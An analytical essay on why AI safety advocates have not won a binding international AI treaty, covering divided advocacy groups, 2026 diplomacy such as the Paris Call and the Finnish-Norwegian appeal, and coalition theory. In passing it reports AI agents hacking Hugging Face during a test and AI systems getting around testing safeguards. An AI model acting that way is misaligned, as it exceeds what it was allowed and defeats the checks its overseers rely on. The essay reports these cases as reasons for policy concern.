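# Why the AI safety movement has not won binding international rules: divided advocacy and attempts to build coalitions

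## Who makes up the movement and what international rules exist

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, policy groups and campaigners concerned mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including people losing control of it. Many want binding international rules, meaning obligations that states accept in law, usually by ratifying a treaty. Some want states to cap how capable an AI system may become, while others would settle for compulsory safety tests in every country. As of December 2026, no treaty requires either. Governments have issued declarations and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations, and companies have made pledges, but governments and companies can abandon these without breaking international law.

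One explanation blames the advocates, who disagree about which risks matter, what to ask for and whom to work with. On this view, politicians hear conflicting demands and do little. The rival view is that powerful states and companies do not want limits and would have refused a united movement just as firmly.

### The groups and their demands

For most of its history the movement worked out of public view. People who feared catastrophe took safety research jobs at the leading AI companies, joined governments, or lobbied from think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, calls this approach the "inside game". Insiders mostly ask governments for technical measures: tests for dangerous capabilities, disclosure of the results, and public bodies with enough expertise to check them. They have had some success. President Biden's executive order of October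 2023 included transparency rules. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from the big laboratories to evaluate models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included requirements that safety advocates had championed, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But President Trump rescinded the Biden order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. The order also came from a single government and the act from a single bloc, so neither needed a treaty.

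A newer wing campaigns in public for a pause or a ban. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer that the group is open to anyone who is worried about AI, for any reason, and backs its proposed solutions. PauseAI forbids members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational and wants nobody to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. These campaigners tend to distrust the insiders. De Simone complained that some safety people still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race.

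The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 with more than 35 staff, belongs partly to both camps. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to enforce a list of measures immediately. Companies would need a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. They would be liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives in serious cases. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and would shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. These demands are drastic, but a country could carry out each one by itself. Aguirre's list did not include a treaty, even at the General Assembly, where the world's governments had gathered.

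The AI ethics community focuses on the harm people suffer now from discrimination by automated systems, surveillance and unaccountable companies. It includes the AI Now Institute in New York and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Researchers in this community call for audits, privacy law, limits on biometric surveillance and curbs on corporate power. Some regard talk of extinction as a distraction that benefits the companies. Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, uses "AI safety" for everything from existential risk to bias and privacy, but many ethics researchers would not accept that label for their own work.

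Other groups came to AI from other causes. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI and won contract terms on it, and other unions want protection for jobs. Child-safety groups want age limits on chatbots and liability when a product harms a minor. Residents in many places are fighting data centres. Populists on the American right and left, such as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, attack the power of a few technology companies. Religious leaders have been more interested in international law than most of these groups, and Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI in his peace message for January 2024. The rest are usually in dispute with an employer, a company or a national legislature. So the groups differ over the content of a treaty, and many have never asked for one.

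### From declaration to treaty

States can start treaty negotiations through an existing body, such as the UN General Assembly, or a group of willing governments can call its own conference. The choice of forum matters because some bodies act by majority vote and others need consensus, which gives every member a veto. Diplomats then negotiate a text and adopt it.

States then sign the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but the terms do not yet bind it. To be bound, the state must ratify the treaty by giving its formal consent, usually after its parliament approves. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty must also enter into force, on a condition that the negotiators wrote into it, often a minimum number of ratifications. That condition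 can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify, and thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force.

An international rule binds the states that consent to it, even if nobody can check whether they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has bound its parties since 1975 without an inspectorate. Verification means the inspections, reports and monitoring that parties use to check that everyone is complying. For advanced AI, it would have to cover data centres, which private companies mostly own. Companies are not parties to treaties, so each state would also have to pass domestic law to bind the firms on its territory.

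Diplomats usually use words like "declaration", "call" and "compact" for agreements that are not meant to create legal duties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which states began signing in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how powerful a system may become.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

International diplomacy on advanced AI began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define risks they would treat as intolerable. Summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain declined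 to sign the closing statement in Paris. None of the four summits created a legal obligation. The agenda also widened, as the summits' titles show, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Two months after the Paris summit, Hung (2025) warned in *Breaking Down AI Safety* that a widening scope without a focused agenda could spread participants' attention thin and lead to shallow engagement.

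The UN's arrangements are more permanent. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts who assess the evidence but do not prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to every state. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before. That reach is impressive, but it also suggests that most foreign ministries are far from ready to negotiate. The London policy institute Chatham House credits the panel and the Dialogue with signalling a willingness to talk, but warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus tends to weaken texts to what every state will accept.

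In September 2026 the subject became central to the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. According to Aguirre's institute, the scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". Over the summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Also on 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. These proposals go further than any of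 the summit declarations.

On the Tuesday, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Guterres told the competitors the same day that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI that week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Raising a concern in a speech is easy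 for a leader, so the 32 signatures are better evidence of intent than the 135 speeches.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first day's supporters, including six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Four civil society bodies also backed it, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined a day later, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters.

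The signatories made many commitments, but in soft language. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, both during training and after release. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The parties agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them share news of serious incidents. The text also includes a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a country could comply with weak ones. The wording also varies slightly between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*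 (2026), the French presidency's version, and the Dutch version both list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word.

The Paris Call sets no deadline and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the document too weak. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA's criticism is fair, and the episode is also a small piece of evidence for the fragmentation thesis, since some safety organisations endorsed a text that others found inadequate.

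Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with a call for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted it ready within a year. Gill had already told journalists that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. On 24 November, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres again urged states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument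 on lethal autonomous weapons. He was therefore asking for a treaty on one military use of AI but something milder for the technology in general. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the framework will need a new sponsor.

The most recent proposal comes from Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. The public should be able to trust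 that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact. Burnham's office did not mention a treaty in its announcement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

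States have not even decided to negotiate a treaty on advanced AI in general.

### The claim and how to test it

Blaming division for the lack of a treaty involves two claims that need different evidence. The first is that advocacy groups with overlapping aims pursue separate demands, audiences and alliances without coordinating. The second is that this fragmentation has helped prevent a treaty.

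Disagreement alone does not establish the first part. The climate movement also has many disagreements, and Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that its patchwork of groups works because they share an overall goal. Stronger evidence would be that AI groups rarely campaign together, back rival bills, draw on separate funders and networks, or rank the remedies so differently that no common demand is possible. Regular joint work, or a large overlap in what they ask for, would be evidence against it. A journalist writing in Transformer in late 2025 had the impression of little cohesion between striking writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study the singularity. That sounds right, but measurements would be stronger evidence than one journalist's impression.

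The second part is much harder to show. Hung asserts a version of it, writing that a fragmented landscape "disincentivizes cooperation" and holds back a governance framework. But Hung is describing governments, companies and academics as well as campaigners, and proposes more specialised meetings alongside the broad ones, which is different from calling for everyone to unite. Good evidence would be a government that was ready to act but held back because advocates gave it contradictory advice, or opponents who used a split to defeat a measure. Campaigns on other issues that stalled while divided and won once united would also help, as would experiments showing that advocates lose public support when they quarrel.

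Several findings would weaken the case that division among campaigners explains the lack of binding rules. United campaigns may have failed whenever the major powers objected, or divided ones may have won. Officials may also have reasons for refusing that unity among campaigners would not change, such as competition with a rival state. Chatham House gives roughly this kind of explanation, blaming deadlock between the great powers, weak institutions and the strength of private companies, and expects that durable rules may come only after a crisis. The lack of negotiations could also be causing the division. Campaigners on other issues have often had a draft text to rally around, but no state has opened negotiations on advanced AI, so groups have little reason to settle their differences over what a treaty should contain.

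The autumn of 2026 provides the first evidence, though it is ambiguous. Governments moved further in three months than in the previous three years, and they gave incidents and expert warnings as their reasons. The Finnish and Norwegian text cites AI systems that had bypassed their safeguards, and Burnham cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. These incidents and warnings did not require advocates to agree with one another. But the institute is one of the insiders' achievements, so the movement may have contributed more to the shift than the speeches suggest.

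## The argument that division weakens advocates, and the arguments against it

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), the fullest statement of the case against division, predates the current diplomacy. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote nearly two years before ChatGPT, about a community made up mostly of researchers who advised on policy. They saw a "fuzzy split" between people who studied near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and people who studied long-term ones, such as machines with general abilities at or above the human level. They suspected that both sides exaggerated their differences, but they also thought that believing in a division could make it real.

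### How division could cost influence

Stix and Maas argue that advocates can influence a policy field while it is young, because officials have not settled how to describe the problem or which tools to use on it. Later, the descriptions become harder to change, companies and agencies acquire a stake in them, and early choices constrain later ones. Stix and Maas feared that the political mood would turn against regulation, or that better-organised communities would get their own picture of AI accepted first. They already saw public discussion drifting towards talk of an arms race. On this view, advocates who spend the early years arguing with each other may miss their best chance to shape policy.

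The diplomacy of autumn 2026 showed that an incident can reopen a debate that seemed closed.

Advocates also compete for attention, because ministers and journalists have limited time for AI. If ethics researchers think time spent on extinction is taken from discrimination, and safety researchers think the reverse, each side has a reason to belittle the other's cause. Stix and Maas think this reduces both sides' legitimacy, and that open quarrels may "poison the well", leaving officials with a low opinion of everyone involved. One such quarrel began in March 2023, when a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how other researchers who worked on the harms of AI attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks. But attention may not be a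 fixed quantity, since a scandal over one kind of harm could make a minister more curious about the rest. Bristow and colleagues list this question among the disputes that researchers could settle with data.

The last harm from division is a loss of status with policymakers. Stix and Maas worried that policymakers would see a divided AI community as a collection of interest groups rather than an epistemic community. Political scientists use "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom policymakers trust because they broadly agree on a problem and its remedy. Such a network can help officials decide what the problem is in the first place. Officials also listen to interest groups, but they weigh each group's demands against those of others, including industry.

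Something like this has happened. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, reports that politicians no longer want a neutral expert to explain the new technology to them, and now treat advice on AI much like any other lobbying. But Leicht attributes this change to policymakers becoming familiar with the debate and believing they understand it, which would have happened even if the movement had been united.

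Bristow and colleagues add a danger that Stix and Maas did not discuss. When people sort themselves into two camps, each camp loses its "surprising validators", the members who sometimes side with the opposition and so make its views credible to their own friends. Political parties can easily adopt such camps, which would probably lead to deadlock over regulation. At the time, Bristow and colleagues found people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, so the parties had not yet taken over the dispute.

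These costs matter for a treaty only if unity gives advocates more influence. Stix and Maas base their proposal on the explicit assumption that a community has significantly more influence as a united front than as many subgroups. They give three historical parallels, from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence, but they do not test the assumption, and they concede that it was too early to say how division was affecting AI policy.

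Researchers who study lobbying have tested a similar claim, that joining a coalition helps groups win, with mixed results. Early American studies found no correlation between joining a coalition and winning, or a negative one, perhaps because groups look for allies when they expect to lose. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019), which covered 50 issues in five European countries, found that policymakers do reward diversity in a coalition, but that the costs and benefits of uniting different kinds of group vary a lot from issue to issue. Coalitions of similar groups were more likely to succeed on issues that attracted little public attention, while diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues.

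If this carries over to AI, the most effective kind of alliance has changed. In 2021 AI policy was a specialist subject, and a small circle of like-minded experts may have worked best. By late 2026 it was a subject for heads of government, which favours a broad alliance. But Junk compared coalitions with one another, not united advocates with divided ones, and European domestic policy differs greatly from a treaty that rival powers must all accept.

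### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas propose an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people back the same concrete policy while still disagreeing about why it is right. They do not want the two communities to merge, because they think variety is generally healthy in a research field and that some projects will only ever interest one side.

They took the idea from constitutional law. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes reach decisions in a society with no shared philosophy. They agree on the outcome and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. Two judges might agree that a city cannot ban a particular march, even though one values free speech for the sake of democracy and the other for the sake of the individual. If they cannot agree even on a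 narrow explanation, they look for a more specific point on which they can.

Stix and Maas would use this device where two conditions hold: the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and a practical problem cannot wait. They credit agreements of this kind with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. For AI they suggest four areas:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One side worries about crime and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the open development of very advanced systems.
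- International regulation of military AI.
- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that cannot tell what is true will handle any AI risk badly.
- Limits on technology that lets authorities or companies steer what people see and do. Near-term researchers object to surveillance, and long-term researchers fear that one generation could fix its values in place for good.

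They also suggest joint research on what works, such as whether companies fix a flawed product after someone names it publicly and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do.

This list is modest by the standards of 2026. Nothing on it would cap the capability of an AI system, and only military regulation obviously calls for a treaty. Military AI also fits the theory poorly. Stix and Maas noted in 2021 that activists, lawyers and institutions from both camps, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on it for years. Yet that cooperation has not been enough even to open the treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons that Guterres wants.

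Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in their remedy. One is that it is brittle, because people who never examined their disagreement do not know which issues will end their agreement. Two groups might campaign together for compulsory safety tests, then fall out when a model first fails, because one group wants the developer to fix the model and the other wants the research to stop.

Such an agreement is also a stopgap. A community that rushes to support one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. Anyone who proposes the agreement also assumes that the matter is urgent and the dispute intractable, which others may deny.

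The third weakness is that the parties may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst of both worlds, since the parties stop debating their principles and still get no policy. Governments and companies easily do the same, as in the Paris Call, whose "rigorous" standards each country sets for itself.

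Some writers defend vague agreements. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separates agreements on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices, and considers abstractions crucial when writing a constitution. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defends the loose terms of a 2025 statement against superintelligence in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He explains that they were deliberate, because experts and legislators can work out the wording once there is political will for a ban. An OpenAI employee replied that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and that laws built on the statement would turn out badly. Both have a point at different stages of a campaign, because a loose demand can put a subject on the agenda, but diplomats cannot negotiate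 over a term that the demand's supporters define differently.

### A shared battle against the companies

A bolder case for alliance appeared in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 was released. On this view, the ethics and safety communities can keep their separate reasons for concern and still work together, because both object to harm that comes from decisions a handful of companies make without anyone's permission. These companies cause harm if today's systems are stupid and are put in charge of things they cannot handle, and they would be risking everyone's lives if superintelligence is close. Campaigners can therefore oppose the companies without first settling which of these is true.

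The two communities' remedies also overlap. Both could support slowing or stopping the riskiest research, countering exaggerated claims and letting the public decide whether to build such systems at all. They could use liability and competition law, copyright suits and controls on computing power. They would also learn from each other. Ethics researchers have thought harder about corporate power and have been better at challenging hype, while safety researchers bring urgency and a habit of planning for systems that do not exist yet. Both also face enthusiasts who want faster AI development and see the two communities as much the same. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* restated the practical case for cooperation in 2026, arguing that protests built on hedged demands about future superintelligence can rally only so many people.

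This argument gives allies a common opponent, which probably unites them more than a shared clause in a bill would. It is less convincing as an account of the danger, because governments and armies also want powerful AI, and a state laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could. Someone who fears extinction would have to oppose a government project as strongly as a corporate one, while people who mainly fear concentrated power might object to the international authority needed to enforce a ban.

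Many ethics researchers also reject an alliance with AI safety advocates. In a July 2023 post quoted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists who described a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She called the framing ahistorical and said the safety side was making noise about fears "inspired by fantasies". An alliance would require critics like Bender to lend credibility to claims they consider false. According to Bristow and colleagues, some other ethics researchers set a condition for an alliance. They want the safety side to admit that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, privacy and pay.

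Joining a large alliance can also hurt safety advocates, who may stop saying things that would embarrass their allies and think less clearly as a result. Supporters of such alliances accept that this is a real drawback, but reply that no group knows everything and that allies bring knowledge of their own.

### The case for many separate groups

Other scholars doubt that a movement needs a unified public position. Groups can divide the work, with one drafting amendments while another marches, and a union can reach workers who would never read a think tank's report. A confrontational group may make a moderate one look reasonable, though it can also damage the moderate group's reputation.

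Much of the evidence comes from campaigns for gay and transgender rights. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025) describes organisations that pursued a common political agenda but took on different roles according to their position, expertise and willingness to disrupt. Some worked inside institutions and others outside, and some used persuasion while others used disruption. *Niche Activism* (Levitsky, 2007), a study of the same movement in Chicago, rejects the usual view that specialised groups must be either competing for resources or divided by ideology. It found that activists there fitted very different organisations into one coherent movement identity.

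Some research also supports tailoring demands to the audience. *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment* (2020), a study of American antinuclear activism, argues that protests are more likely to succeed when their claims fit the target and their tactics are varied. For AI, that would favour making different demands of a chip maker and a parliament.

Having separate groups also means that a movement has other strategies under way if one fails. Nobody knows whether governments will respond better to private advice or to crowds, or whether transparency rules would lead to stricter limits or relieve the pressure for them. In *On Choosing Where to Stand*, Yarmel (2021) makes the case for variety using the division of cognitive labour, an idea from the study of science that a research community can do better when some of its members pursue a less favoured theory. Yarmel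 argues that activists usually judge each approach on its own merits, when they should ask which approaches their movement already has and which it lacks. By this reasoning, a tenth group of policy advisers may add less than a first group of trade unionists, even if advising is the better strategy overall.

Quarrels also do not always discredit the people who have them. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) argues that the dispute between Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois clarified the directions activism could take. Washington advised Black Americans to seek gradual progress and accommodate white oppression, while Du Bois wanted persistent agitation and direct action. The AI safety movement has a comparable argument over whether companies can police themselves, and suppressing it for the sake of unity would hide a choice that governments have to make.

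These arguments are a good defence of variety but a weaker one of fragmentation. Buchter and Lobbedez describe organisations that collaborated on one agenda, which fragmented groups do not. Specialisation can also arise without any plan. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a study of the American peace, women's and environmental movements, found that competition between organisations led them to adopt narrower goals and tactics. The range of AI groups may therefore result more from competition for members and money than from a sensible division of work.

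Even an amicable division can leave shared problems unattended. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for an arrangement in which one community takes fairness, the other takes alignment (making AI systems do what people want), and they never discuss how the two interact. This keeps a coalition visible, but it also allows each community to mention the other's concerns as cover without changing anything it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the communities to work together on shared problems and say plainly where they cannot agree. They admit that this preference may lead them to underrate confrontation, which can be useful when compromise would dilute regulation.

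A treaty also limits how far advocacy groups can diverge. They can use different messages and tactics for years, but diplomats will eventually negotiate a single text. A group that wants a ban and a group that wants disclosure then have to decide whether they can accept the same article.

### Alliances that depend on a confused word

A different worry is that a movement can unite too easily. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance whose members rally around the same word but mean different things by it. The idea came from conversations between 2008 and 2018, in which Critch asked dozens of people, mostly academics, to describe the process they meant by "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) lists 17 answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose,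 the capacity for pleasure and pain, and being awake. More than 80 per cent of the people who heard about the other answers seemed surprised by them, yet nearly everyone agreed that consciousness was valuable.

Critch argues that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. A precise definition would break the alliance into factions, so members resist one, sometimes deliberately and sometimes from habit. The evidence is thin. Critch reported roughly thirty conversations from memory, and a reader who recommended the essay to the forum still thought it did not argue especially well that an alliance around consciousness exists. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is easy to recognise in politics.

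"Safety" and "alignment" are probably terms that unite people who mean different things by them. The 2026 essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch warns that people building large alliances will encourage others to blur "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". Critch's introduction to the series *Conflationary Alliances* says that big-tent politics, which welcomes people with very different concerns, tends to produce such alliances, although it need not. Critch openly acknowledges the confusion and asks people to take all the meanings seriously.

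The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement know that they disagree about reasons but have agreed on something specific, whereas members of a conflationary alliance think they agree and may have no policy in common. That difference matters for a treaty. Stix and Maas's warning about settling on vague principles describes how an incompletely theorized agreement could turn into the kind of alliance Critch describes.

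People who want to ban superintelligence have particular reason to fear this, because "AI safety" also covers people who are building it. Tegmark divides the community into those who would race to superintelligence safely, usually because they think someone will build it anyway, and those who would not race at all. He says the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second favours binding standards like those for medicines. Leaders of the big AI companies signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside their critics. But when Tegmark offered the 2025 statement against superintelligence to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, none signed.

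One person who replied to Tegmark welcomed the new statement for dissolving a conflationary alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who do not. Others thought that asking people to pick a side would turn a range of opinions into two fixed groups. One of them wanted to seek global coordination while also investing in safety in case coordination failed, and felt that Tegmark's scheme had no room for that position. That is a fair complaint about the labels, but if Tegmark is even roughly right about who favours what, uniting everyone who works on AI safety would not produce a united demand for binding rules.

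### Five groups and one government

Suppose that five equally influential groups lobby one government. Two want a ban on superintelligence, two want transparency rules, and one wants red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that would be prohibited everywhere. The government acts only on demands that at least three groups support. If each group lobbies only for its first choice, nothing passes, although all five want the government to do more.

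Now suppose that four of them can accept red lines: the group that already wanted them, both ban groups and one of the transparency groups. The demand passes with one more supporter than it needs. The ban groups have settled for less than they wanted and one transparency group has backed something other than its first choice, but none of them has changed its mind about extinction or discrimination.

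Agreeing on a slogan would not have worked. If the same four groups had agreed only on "safe AI", each still meaning its own first choice, a government that asked for details would have found two groups wanting a ban, one wanting red lines and one wanting transparency. Quarrelling could also undo the compromise. If public rows led officials to halve the weight they gave each group, four groups would count for two and all five for two and a half, still short of the three needed. Even without quarrels, the compromise is risky, because red lines might prove easy to evade after four groups have used up their influence on them.

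The result depends heavily on how many supporters the government requires. If opponents persuade it to wait for four, the compromise still passes. If it waits for five, the remaining transparency group can block the compromise by holding out. If it waits for six, it would do nothing even if all five groups endorsed the same text. The groups would then need to recruit new allies, or some event would have to make the government easier to persuade.

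## How divided the field is: measurements and accounts from inside

The most detailed measurements of the division are of researchers, who leave a public record of whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used that record to estimate how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### Who writes papers with whom

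Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They searched the papers for 114 keywords from safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 from ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

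The keywords also determined each paper's field. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and one that matched both was "mixed". Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers. They then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. The network has 4,564 authors and excludes anyone with a single paper.

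Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent led to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. (The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the score of each group.)

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the two fields depends on a few brokers. For each pair of safety and ethics researchers, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors, and 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators. In their summary, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the result behind that claim concerns authors. When they deleted the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among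 the rest rose to 90.7 per cent.

### Problems with the figures

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right because 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. The three homophily figures are consistent only if every author belongs to one of two groups, with about 47 per cent of links inside safety, 36 per cent inside ethics and 17 per cent between them. But under the labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, since it would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Every link between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they do not explain how. If they used the larger number of keyword matches, someone with six for safety and five for ethics would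 count as a safety researcher.

The method also produces some homophily by itself. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both their labels. For a person with two papers, the shared one may supply half the score. So co-authors tend to receive the same label even if they chose each other without regard to field.

Some separation is probably still real. With groups of this size, about half of all links would stay within a group if people picked partners at random, well below the observed 83 per cent. But people with two or more papers are less specialised than that figure suggests. Of these, 51 per cent were mixed, compared with only about 9 per cent of people with a single paper.

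The evidence that a few brokers are indispensable is much weaker. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two randomised versions. The first kept the links but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors. The second rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of collaborators the same. The table gives the share of chains between the fields that ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors.

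| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The real network barely differs from the one with shuffled labels. Prolific authors connect most pairs of people in it, whatever their fields. Removing 200 authors reduced connections by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one, which does not support Roytburg and Miller's claim that connections collapse much faster in the real network. They also stress that the share of chains carried by the top 1 per cent of authors fell from 58 per cent to zero after 100 people were removed. That group has only about 46 people, so the removal probably took out all of them, and the figure fell to zero in both randomised networks too.

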